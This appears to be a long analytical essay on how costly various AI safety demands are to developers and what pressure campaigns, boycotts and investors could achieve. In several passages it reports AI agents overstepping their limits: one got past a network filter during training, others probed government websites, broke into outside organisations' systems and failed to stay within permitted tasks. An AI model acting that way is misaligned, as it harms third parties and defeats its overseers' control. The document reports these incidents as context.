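Most of the revenue is the same with or without the delay, and the loss is the length of the delay times the growth in run rate. If the run rate rises from $70 billion to $140 billion in a year, a two-week delay costs (2/52) × 70, or about $2.7 billion. With steady growth, that is about 2.6% of the $105 billion the developer would otherwise have earned that year. The starting figure is close to what Axios reported for OpenAI in late September 2026, citing unnamed sources, and the doubling is an assumption.

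The path between the two endpoints matters very little. If revenue compounds instead of rising in a straight line, the answer is still $2.7 billion to the nearest hundred million. Changing the other assumptions makes far more difference:

| Assumption | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| Two-week delay, run rate doubles from $70bn | $2.7bn in a year |
| Run rate grows by half instead | $1.3bn in a year |
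| Run rate does not grow | Nothing |
| Run rate doubles, but the developer catches up after three months | $0.7bn |
| Run rate doubles again in the second year and the developer never catches up | $8.1bn over two years |
| Three-month delay | $15bn in a year |
| Six-month delay | $26bn in a year |

For the two longest delays, the table assumes that revenue stalls and then resumes its old path. The simple formula assumes that revenue falls back to an earlier level, which overstates the loss, giving $35 billion for a six-month delay.

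Some of these assumptions overstate the developer's loss. Some growth comes from hiring salespeople and opening data centres rather than from new models. If half the growth would have happened anyway, the loss halves. The lost profit is also smaller than the lost revenue, because a developer that sells less has fewer queries to process. But the formula also leaves out customers who move to a rival during the delay and stay there, which understates the loss.

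### Ranking the demands

Developers publish little about what safety work costs them, so any ranking rests on assumptions. As a benchmark, cage-free eggs cost McDonald's about 0.03% of sales. The same share of a $70 billion run rate is about $22 million a year, enough for 22 experienced employees if each costs $1 million a year in pay, equipment and overheads. The staff numbers in the next table are guesses chosen to show orders of magnitude, and the delay figures come from the formula above.

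| Demand | Assumed burden | Cost in the first year | Multiple of the egg benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 5 staff | $5m | 0.2 |
| Allow outside testing before release | 20 staff, no delay | $20m | 0.9 |
| Strengthen security and monitoring | 500 staff, and a 1% slower year | $1.2bn | 55 |
| Delay a release by two weeks | Next model arrives on time six months later | $1.3bn | 60 |
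| Pause training for two weeks | Every later model slips by two weeks | $2.7bn | 120 |
| Pause training for six months | Every later model slips by six months | $26bn | 1,200 |

Writing a framework and hosting testers cost about as much, in proportion, as cage-free eggs did. But outside testing becomes much more expensive if it delays a release, at about $0.7 billion per week under the same assumptions as the two-week release delay. A campaign for pre-release testing will therefore meet much less resistance if testers can start before the developer finishes training, although they would then examine an earlier version of the model than the one released.

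Security and monitoring rank higher than one might guess, mainly because they slow progress. More than half of their $1.2 billion cost comes from losing 1% of the year's progress to extra approvals, restricted access and false alarms, and the rest is the 500 salaries. The actual slowdown could easily be 0.1% or several percent, which would change the order of the middle rows.

Pausing training sets a developer back more than delaying a release for the same length of time. A developer that holds back a finished model can keep working on the next one, so it may be back on schedule within months. If it stops training, the next model is late too, and so is the one after that.

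The table leaves out another cost, computing power. Any that goes to safety research is unavailable for training or serving customers, and a promise to supply it is harder to check than a published document. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team the following year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its share.

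Developers were more willing to publish a safety framework than to promise in it that they would halt development, which fits the ranking fairly well. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, organised an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training its most powerful systems for six months, but no leading developer announced that it would.

### What a campaign would have to threaten

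An expensive demand can still succeed if refusing it costs more. *Corporate Campaigns*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to work out how large a demand can be. Drawing on studies of share prices after scandals and campaigns, it concludes that a successful campaign or exposé lowers a company's value by roughly 1–5% in the short to medium term. For the American food and grocery business, which it values at $750 billion, that means $7.5–37.5 billion of possible damage, compared with about $6 billion to convert the country's egg farms to cage-free.

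That comparison is too favorable to the campaigners. It assumes that every company in the industry faces a successful campaign at the same time. The $6 billion would also have fallen first on farmers, while the grocers faced the bad publicity. The article acknowledges that the underlying studies look mostly at campaigns famous enough for researchers to notice.

Still, the 1–5% range allows a rough test. Consider a developer worth $1 trillion whose value rises in line with its run rate. If the run rate doubles every year, a two-week delay leaves the company worth about 2.6%, or $26 billion, less than it would have been. A successful campaign would cost it $10–50 billion. Even at the top of that range, a two-week pause would be cheaper only if the developer put the campaign's chance of success above 50%. At a 10% chance, the expected damage is $1–5 billion, which is far too little to justify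 a pause, but the developer would readily spend $20 million a year on hosting evaluators to avoid it.

Investors might ignore a two-week delay, which would make the real threshold much lower. Nobody has measured either quantity for an AI developer. But the cheap and expensive demands differ so much in cost that the result for most of them would hold even if the figures were wrong.

### The stoppages of 2026

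In 2026 developers did take some of the expensive measures. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers. The pause ended within weeks, and any product it delayed was probably a later one. The formula's $2.7 billion is best read as an upper limit, because OpenAI stopped only part of its training.

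A second stoppage followed in September. By OpenAI's account, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to OpenAI. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the tasks and systems it had permission to work on.

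Anthropic faced similar disruption. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that after Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests, the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations, reassigned engineers and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated task in which a model practises, so pausing some of them slows training without stopping it.

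All of these measures came after incidents, which makes it hard to credit campaigners with any of them. The first warning did come from outside, when Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. By mid-September a US senator had opened an inquiry into the break-in. Such publicity raises the expected damage from carrying on as before, which is what a campaign tries to do. But the incidents also changed what the companies' managers knew about their own systems. A developer whose agents keep escaping from test environments has reasons to stop training even without publicity.

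The shelved release is the clearest case because the decision followed internal tests rather than an attack on someone else. OpenAI might have feared bad press if GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved after release. It might also have judged that businesses would not want an agent that exceeded its permissions. Either motive could explain the decision, and the public record does not distinguish between them.

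Timing matters more to campaigners than credit. After an incident, a company can accept a pause it would have refused a month earlier, so a campaign is better placed if it has already written its demand. The companies also set the terms of the 2026 stoppages themselves. OpenAI chose how long its August pause would last, and it will decide when its safeguards are good enough to end the September one.

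### Whether safety pays for itself

This analysis treats safety as a cost, but many people in the industry would call it an investment. A developer that prevents a disaster keeps its customers, avoids lawsuits and does not have to stop work for weeks to find out what went wrong. On that view, conceding costs less than the table shows and may even save money.

Animal advocates have made the same argument about chickens. In *Mitigating economic and environmental impacts is critical to delivering better welfare* (2024), Compassion in Food Business, the charity's food-business arm, complained that the ADAS study left out the benefits of healthier birds, such as lower mortality, lower antibiotic use and better meat. Those savings are real but smaller than the costs. Wageningen expects antibiotic use to fall by 80–85%, but its cost model already accounts for mortality and feed, and the meat still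 comes out 19.4% more expensive.

Costs can fall with practice, though. Greg Herbruck, a Michigan egg farmer who supplies McDonald's, told Kowitt that 5–7% of his cage-free hens died, compared with the nearly 12% researchers recorded on the trial farm. It had taken him 18 years to reach that rate. AI developers are beginning the same process with embedded evaluators and agent monitoring, and the slowdown may be worst in the first year.

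Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year on better monitoring, and a serious incident would force it to stop training for four weeks. On the earlier assumptions, that stoppage would cost about $5.4 billion, so the monitoring pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of such an incident by a little more than nine percentage points. After the summer of 2026, that does not look hard to achieve. A two-week delay to every release is harder to justify on this basis, because it would have to lower the chance by about 50 points.

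The argument from trust is less certain. *Corporate Campaigns* offers a little support, citing a study in which Reebok's share price rose 1.65% after it agreed to phase out sweatshop labour. Between 2008 and 2018, shoppers paid an average of 13.8% more for eggs labelled cage-free, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. But the largest group of consumers in Caputo and colleagues' survey, 55%, chose mainly on price and made no distinction between cage-free eggs and others. More than half of those surveyed did not know whether their grocery store had made a cage-free pledge. A company earns no trust from a pledge its customers have never heard of, but a bank deciding whether to let AI agents into its systems will probably examine the supplier more closely than a shopper examines a carton of eggs.

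## Trace the revenue: who could take their money elsewhere

The egg campaigns drew much of their force from food companies' fear of losing shoppers. A company that sells mainly to other businesses has less to fear from the same publicity, because most people who read about the campaign aren't its customers. The purchasing managers and engineers who choose its products do so on price, quality and reliability. When a bank uses an AI model to answer its customers' questions, those customers seldom know which model it is.

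Selling to businesses does not fully protect a company from pressure campaigns. Cage-free campaigners reached egg farmers by pressing the grocers and restaurant chains that bought their eggs. So an AI developer's exposure depends on how much it earns from individuals and how easily its business customers could leave.

### Who pays the developers

Anthropic has published the most detail, because it plans to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must submit before such a sale, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added third-quarter figures. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

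Most of that money comes from customers who pay for what they use. Anthropic expects such income to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue" (quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026)). Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on a confidential draft, gives 2025 revenue of about $3.8 billion from usage and $789 million from subscriptions. This split only roughly separates businesses from consumers, since a law firm can buy subscriptions for its staff and a hobbyist can pay by use. For the business share, we have to rely on analysts, who put it at 80% (PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm) or about 85% (InterCapital (2026), an asset manager).

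| How one divides Anthropic's revenue | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| By billing | 83% usage, 17% subscriptions | 2025 |
| By type of customer (analysts' estimates) | 80–85% businesses | Mid-2026 |
| By size of customer | 74% from customers spending $100,000 or more | Year to September 2026 |
| By sales channel | 48% through cloud providers' marketplaces | 2026, first half or first nine months depending on the report |
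| By largest customers | About 25% from five customers | January–September 2026 |

The figure for customer size comes from Sacra, a firm that compiles company finances. It counts more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they paid $26.1 billion, or about $2.2 million each on average. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the remaining 26%, an average of roughly $230 each, which is close to the price of a year's subscription at $20 a month.

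Anthropic depends slightly less on its largest customers than it did in 2025, when two customers each supplied 12% of its revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%, but five together paid about $8.3 billion. On average, each paid at a rate of about $2.2 billion a year, as much as nine million people paying $20 a month. Anthropic has not named these customers, so a campaign would have to identify them before it could pressure them.

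OpenAI earns more from individuals, but the evidence is older and vaguer. In late 2024 it told Bloomberg that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025). In 2026 InterCapital still described OpenAI's revenue as consumer-dominated. OpenAI has pursued business customers aggressively since 2024, so the consumer share may well have fallen.

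The two companies also count sales differently. When a customer buys Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Amazon or Google, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Reuters estimated the cut at $351 million for 2025, so subtracting it would lower Anthropic's revenue that year by about 8%, and most of the remainder would still come from businesses.

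Google's figures are the least helpful because its parent company, Alphabet, reports revenue for Google Services, which is mostly advertising, and Google Cloud, but not separately for Gemini, Google's AI model. Someone who deletes the Gemini app in protest will probably keep using Google Search, and Google will keep selling ads beside the results. But Gemini has a large audience to lose. Emarketer, a market research firm, forecasts that ChatGPT will reach 36.6% of American internet users in 2026, Gemini 27.4% and Claude 5.4%, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

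A consumer boycott therefore threatens OpenAI much more than Anthropic, and threatens Google mainly if it spreads beyond AI.

### How hard it is to leave

A ChatGPT subscriber can cancel and install a rival's app within a few minutes. The main things they could lose are their past conversations and whatever the chatbot has learned about them. ChatGPT lets users export their conversations, and by March 2026 Claude could import a user's stored details from other chatbots.

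Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut or cancel their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Customers who connect their own software to Claude pay by the token (a fragment of text, often part of a word) and promise no minimum, according to InterCapital. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* thought the revenue looked "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". PitchBook, however, takes roughly the view that contracts hold business customers in place, while consumers stay out of habit.

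Buyers seem to want to avoid long contracts. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises them to resist such contracts. Michael Levine, the finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, said in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet when "someone can jump over everybody else" with the next model.

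Businesses find it hard to switch AI suppliers mostly because of work they have already done. Their engineers have written and tested instructions for one model and built other software around the results, and their security staff have approved one supplier. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a survey of 500 American executives by Zapier, an automation company, which found that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. A planned move over several months would be much less disruptive than the sudden shutdown Zapier asked about. Zapier also sells software that connects to many AI suppliers, so it benefits if executives worry about relying on one.

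In the summer of 2026, Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models and could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. Jan Karstens, the technology chief at the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams that had planned for losing a supplier "barely noticed" and everyone else had to scramble. The number of customers who would have to scramble may be growing. In the last quarter of 2025, about 30% of Anthropic's large customers used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications. By the third quarter of 2026, more than half did.

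A company that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud service has its bill and its security approval with Amazon. Amazon sells other developers' models too, so the company could switch to one of those without a new supplier. Buying through a cloud provider also hides the developer's name and gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft influence over which models their customers notice. Anthropic warns investors that these cloud companies, which build competing models, could favour their own.

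Businesses do switch AI suppliers when they see an advantage. In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp that Axios reported. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, according to figures Rijo (2026) took from the filings for *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown partly to models that customers liked less than OpenAI's, while noting claims that summer is a slack season. Customers who pay by use can punish a supplier without cancelling, by sending some of their work to a competitor.

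So far, price and quality seem to have driven these movements. Anthropic similarly warned investors that customers might spend less or switch to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). A campaign about safety would have to persuade buyers that an unsafe supplier would also serve them badly. That argument became easier to make after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' systems.

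### The QuitGPT boycott

Consumers have already tried to punish one developer, OpenAI. On 27 February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight, and the Trump administration cut the company off. Within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI would supply its models for the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement included "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force". Critics who examined the agreement objected that its terms let the Pentagon police itself, according to Distractify's *People Are Boycotting ChatGPT Over OpenAI's Recent Deal With the Pentagon*.

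A group called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT. On its website, the group said ChatGPT had taken "Trump's killer robot deal" and listed substitutes, including Claude, Gemini and several open-source chatbots. Common Dreams' *'Don't Support Bootlickers'* quotes the group's argument that it could "push OpenAI over the edge" because ChatGPT was losing market share, OpenAI was losing three times what it earned, and many of ChatGPT's users were young, progressive and unaware of the alternatives.

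QuitGPT first claimed that 1.5 million people had cancelled their subscriptions or stopped using ChatGPT. Within days it claimed more than 2.5 million, but that total also included people who had pledged to stop or had shared news of the boycott on social media, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* calls the 2.5 million "engagements", so one person may have been counted more than once. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if every engagement had been a different person leaving for good, OpenAI would have lost about 0.3% of those users.

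The most widely repeated number came from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app downloads and use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to about four times Friday's number. Lee did not say how many people deleted the app, so the loss could have been small or serious.

Sensor Tower's later average put daily uninstalls at three times their usual level over the four days from 28 February. If one user in 2,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, ChatGPT would lose an extra 0.4% of its app users over those four days. If the ordinary rate is one in 200, the extra loss is 4%, which any company would notice. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

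Sensor Tower's other estimates, less often quoted, say more about how many people left:

| Measure | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT app uninstalls, US, 28 February | +295% | The day before |
| ChatGPT daily app users, US, 28 February | −13% | The day before |
| ChatGPT daily app users, US, after that weekend | −2% | The week before |
| ChatGPT website visits, US, 1 March | −17% | The week before |
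| ChatGPT daily users, worldwide, 2 March | +3% | The day before |
| Claude downloads, US, 28 February | +51% | The day before |

American downloads of ChatGPT rose 14% on the Friday and fell 13% on the Saturday, returning to about Thursday's level. Some of Saturday's fall was probably the usual weekend dip, because many people use ChatGPT for work or school. The 17% drop in website visits looks like the best evidence of a real effect, though the weekend also accounts for part of it if Lee compared the two dates she gives, Monday 23 February and Sunday 1 March.

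The United States and Israel attacked Iran on the same Saturday, which may also have contributed to the uninstalls. SlashGear treated the uninstalls as a sign of how unpopular the war was. People angry about the war had reason to dislike a company that had just signed with the Pentagon, so the effects of the war and the deal are hard to separate.

Claude gained from the dispute more clearly than ChatGPT lost. Its American downloads doubled in two days, and it reached first place in Apple's American App Store on 28 February. On 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose about 60% over the Friday and Saturday. But Claude was already climbing the rankings before the dispute, from 124th on 28 January to about 20 places from the top by 22 February. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also 60 times larger, so when Claude's worldwide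 daily users rose 10% on 2 March and ChatGPT's rose 3%, ChatGPT probably gained about 18 times as many people.

### What OpenAI changed

On Monday 2 March, two days after the uninstalls jumped, Altman wrote on X that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He said OpenAI would add protections against surveillance to the contract, including surveillance using data that is not private. He also said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not have access to OpenAI's services unless the two sides changed the contract again.

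OpenAI kept the contract. The changes Altman described affected the terms on surveillance but not those on weapons, and the Pentagon had insisted throughout on using AI for all lawful purposes. The military work then expanded. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, reported on 1 September that the Pentagon was adding ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Until then the platform had offered Gemini, one of the substitutes that QuitGPT recommended.

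Altman gave up very little. He had already said on 27 February that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance, so the revision mostly added to the contract what he had told the public it already contained. Under the decision rule from the egg campaigns, a company will make a concession that small even if it expects the campaign to do little damage.

The boycott could not have achieved much more. Even if all 2.5 million people had been paying $20 a month, which they certainly weren't, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year. By the formula used earlier to price a delay, a two-week pause in training costs a developer more than $600 million if its run rate grows by more than about $16 billion in a year. OpenAI's grew by far more. It had expected about $12 billion in total revenue for 2025, and in September 2026 Axios reported a run rate of nearly $70 billion.

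That growth also suggests the boycott had little lasting effect on OpenAI's size. In June Axios mentioned reports that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets, but the company had just lost ground to Anthropic among businesses, which is a simpler explanation for the shortfall than QuitGPT. Growing business sales could hide a loss of subscribers, but Emarketer's forecast for 2026, which MediaPost published about three months after the boycott, put ChatGPT well ahead of Gemini and far ahead of Claude.

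QuitGPT continued. In June, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as a youth-led movement worried about OpenAI's power and influence. *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (Everything-PR, 2026), from a public-relations trade site, reported that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, well below the March figure of 2.5 million. The later number apparently leaves out people who had only shared a post. The article also covered another of the group's complaints, a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump.

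Brockman's donation shows a weakness in the QuitGPT campaign. Egg campaigners asked for one thing and stopped protesting when they got it. QuitGPT wrote on its website about making "an example of ChatGPT" so that other chief executives would think twice before working with Trump. OpenAI could rewrite a clause about surveillance, but that would not satisfy the aim of making an example of it, and Brockman could not take back a donation he had already made. A company that expects a boycott to continue whatever it does has less reason to concede.

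### Whether the users moved Altman

The revision came soon after the uninstalls, which fits the view that customers forced the change. It came before QuitGPT's protest outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March, so the protest itself cannot have caused it, although the group had already announced its plan to protest.

OpenAI's staff may have mattered as much as its users. AI researchers are scarce and rivals are hiring, so one employee resigning in protest can hurt a developer more than losing thousands of subscribers. Staff at AI companies were circulating letters about military work at the time. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Boycott Threat After Pentagon Deal Sparks Online Backlash* notes that Altman was defending the deal in private discussions as well as on social media.

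In a third account, Altman said he had been trying to "de-escalate things and avoid a much worse outcome" and had handled the announcement badly. If he had always meant to rule out surveillance, he had reason to want clearer wording whether or not anyone deleted an app. But a chief executive would probably give this account whether or not it was true, and it does not explain why the clearer wording was missing on the Friday.

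These explanations are compatible. Anthropic had turned down the Pentagon's terms on the day OpenAI agreed a deal, and users, staff and journalists were all reacting to that embarrassing contrast. Anthropic's refusal gave critics a standard to judge OpenAI by and gave unhappy users another company to switch to. A campaign for a pause in training would have neither unless one of the leading developers had already paused. Otherwise, supporters who cancelled ChatGPT would be moving to another company that was training its next model just as fast.

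### Pressing the customers instead

Campaigners can also follow the egg campaigns more closely by pressuring the businesses that buy AI. More than half of the Fortune 500 each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. Many of them must be banks, shops and airlines that deal with the public and, like McDonald's, have brands to protect.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualizes to about $68 billion, so the earlier cost estimates for a developer with a $70 billion run rate apply to it fairly well. Outside testing before release would cost about $20 million a year, roughly what ten of Anthropic's large customers pay at the average of $2.2 million each. If ten such customers said they would take their work elsewhere unless Anthropic adopted outside testing, it would have a commercial reason to agree, though it would lose less in profit than in revenue if they left. A two-week pause in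 training would cost about $2.7 billion. About 1,200 large customers, a tenth of the total, would have to leave for a year to match that.

Buyers of AI also have less control over the product than buyers of eggs. McDonald's could order cage-free eggs while other restaurants went on buying the ordinary kind. A bank cannot order a version of Claude that Anthropic trained more slowly, because every customer gets the same models. It can ask for things that apply to the supplier as a whole, such as a report from outside testers or prompt notice when an AI agent gets into a system it should not have entered. Charles Radclyffe, who runs the software company EA Global AI, told ITPro that companies should already be asking their AI suppliers what notice they will get before a major change to a model. They could ask who tested the model at the same time.

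## Trace the capital: what investors are betting on and who holds the votes

A bank that buys Claude can ask for test reports and timely warnings, but a company's owners can, in principle, change anything, including who runs it. Egg campaigners bought shares in food companies for that reason. Owners of AI developers are harder to recruit because most invested for profits they expect years from now, and few have enough votes to win.

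### What the developers are worth

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, in the largest share sale on record. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. Anthropic (2026) reports that the sale raised $93.5 billion and that seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price.

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 and closed that day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that they fell below $83 on 24 November, touched $73.85 the next day and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December. At that price the existing shares were worth about $1.63 trillion, against a valuation of $965 billion in the private funding round in May. Including shares that employees and others can still claim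 makes the total about a third larger. At the $83 offer price, Anthropic was worth $1.1 trillion without those shares and $1.5 trillion with them, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

OpenAI is not yet publicly traded. It applied for a listing in June and planned to start trading in 2026, but now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which cites *Financial Times* reporting. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to join.

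OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. Axios's late-September figure of nearly $70 billion therefore looks too high. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has also put the run rate at that time at close to $50 billion. The cost estimates based on $70 billion still fit Anthropic, but for OpenAI they should be nearly 30% lower at the same rate of growth.

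### How little of a valuation rests on today's sales

A share price reflects the profits that buyers expect over a company's whole future. Most of a slow-growing grocer's expected profits come from shops it already runs, while most of an AI developer's come from products it has not built and customers it does not yet have.

Two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, spelled out what investors were betting on. His *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026) valued the company at $1.475 trillion. According to NDTV Profit's *What Is Anthropic Really Worth?* (2026), he assumed that revenue would approach $1 trillion by 2036, that 27.5% of it would be operating profit, and that investors require a return of 9.74% a year. Revenue would have to grow almost fifteenfold from its third-quarter pace. He later lowered the estimate to about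 $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, because he expected higher computing costs and more regulation.

His assumptions make it possible to estimate how much of the valuation depends on current customers. Let S be current yearly sales, m the profit after tax on each dollar of sales, r the return investors require and V the valuation. If sales stayed at S for ever, the business would be worth S × m ÷ r. A permanent loss of 5% of current sales would then remove this share of the valuation:

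0.05 × (S × m) ÷ (r × V)

Kroger is the mature company in this comparison. It reported sales of $147 billion and a profit of $2.7 billion for 2024, and the stock market valued it at roughly $45 billion in early 2025. In the table, its investors' required return is an assumed 7% a year. For the two developers, the table uses Damodaran's margin and required return. After 25% tax, that margin leaves about 21 cents of profit on each dollar of sales.

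| | Kroger | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current yearly sales | $147bn | $68bn | $50bn |
| Valuation | $45bn | $1.63tn | $1.25tn |
| Valuation divided by sales | 0.3 | 24 | 25 |
| Value of current sales, continued for ever | $39bn | $144bn | $106bn |
| The same, as a share of the valuation | 86% | 9% | 8% |
| Share of the valuation that a 5% loss of sales removes | 4.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

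The same boycott would remove ten times as much of Kroger's value as of either developer's. The table overstates the campaigners' effect on the developers, since Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter and does not yet earn close to 21 cents on the dollar. Kroger would probably lose more than 4.3% of its value, because it keeps a little over a fifth of each sale after paying for the goods and cannot cut rent and wages as fast as shoppers leave. Losing 5% of sales would cost it about $1.6 billion before any savings, or two-fifths of its yearly operating profit.

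These figures assume that the lost sales do not change what investors expect of the future. Anthropic would lose 5% of its sales today, but its sales would still approach $1 trillion in 2036. If investors instead expected revenue to be 5% lower in every future year, the whole business would be worth 5% less. Damodaran's valuation implies that the business is worth about $1.7 trillion before subtracting nearly $500 billion for computing contracts and adding cash. A 5% cut would therefore take about $87 billion from shareholders, which is about 6% of their stake and 12 times the $7 billion they would lose if only today's sales fell.

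Campaigners would do better to argue about AI companies' prospects than to count cancelled subscriptions. An investor may ignore angry users but worry that banks will refuse to use AI agents that break into other companies' systems. Damodaran's scenarios for Anthropic's value range from less than zero to $4.04 trillion, so a modest change in investors' expectations for the next ten years could affect its valuation more than any boycott so far.

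Investors who look that far ahead may also mind a pause less than the earlier estimates implied. Those put the cost of a two-week pause at about 2.6% of a developer's value, on the assumption that value rises in step with the run rate. Suppose instead that investors care about the profits of the 2030s, and that a pause of d years makes all of them arrive d years late. The loss is then

V × (1 − (1 + r)^−d)

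A two-week pause would cost Anthropic 0.36% of its value, or about $6 billion, and a six-month pause would cost it 4.5%, or about $74 billion. The formula works only if no competitor takes the developer's customers during the pause. If one did, the profits of the 2030s would be smaller as well as delayed.

### Bills that do not shrink

Anthropic needs cash to pay for data centres, which a high valuation does not itself provide. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to The Tech Portal. The amount due in those 12 months is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone total $252 billion, which it owes "regardless of actual usage", a phrase from the prospectus that Mowshowitz highlights.

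Anthropic's fixed costs magnify the effect of lost sales on its operating loss. At the third-quarter pace, that loss would be about $2.3 billion a year. If revenue fell 5% and costs stayed the same, the loss would grow to $5.7 billion. The real effect would be smaller, because the cloud providers' cut would fall with sales and Anthropic could use the idle chips to train models.

Anthropic could bear such losses for years. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the November share sales brought in almost $118 billion more before fees. Lenders still see some danger, and its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below the grade that many cautious funds require.

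OpenAI has less financial room. It has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. At that rate of loss, the money would last about two and a half years, though some of the loss doesn't use cash, and the computing bills will grow.

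The smaller funding round shows that OpenAI is more exposed to a shortage of cash than to a lower share price. Selling $20 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion gives up 1.6% of the company, compared with 1.4% at the September price, a difference its existing owners can accept. But the round is $10 billion smaller than planned, and that money would have covered more than two months of losses. A campaign that made a few large funds hesitate could therefore cost OpenAI more than one that drove away a million subscribers, who bring in $240 million a year at $20 a month each.

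Some of the largest investors would be poor recruits for a pressure campaign. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in November include makers of the chips it runs on. Amazon and Google, which rent it computing power, each hold a stake that was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. A pause might lower the value of these companies' stakes and would reduce what Anthropic spends with them.

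### How investors responded to the incidents of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI were both private companies when their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, so neither had a publicly traded share price that could fall. The best evidence of any commercial damage comes from their sales and fundraising.

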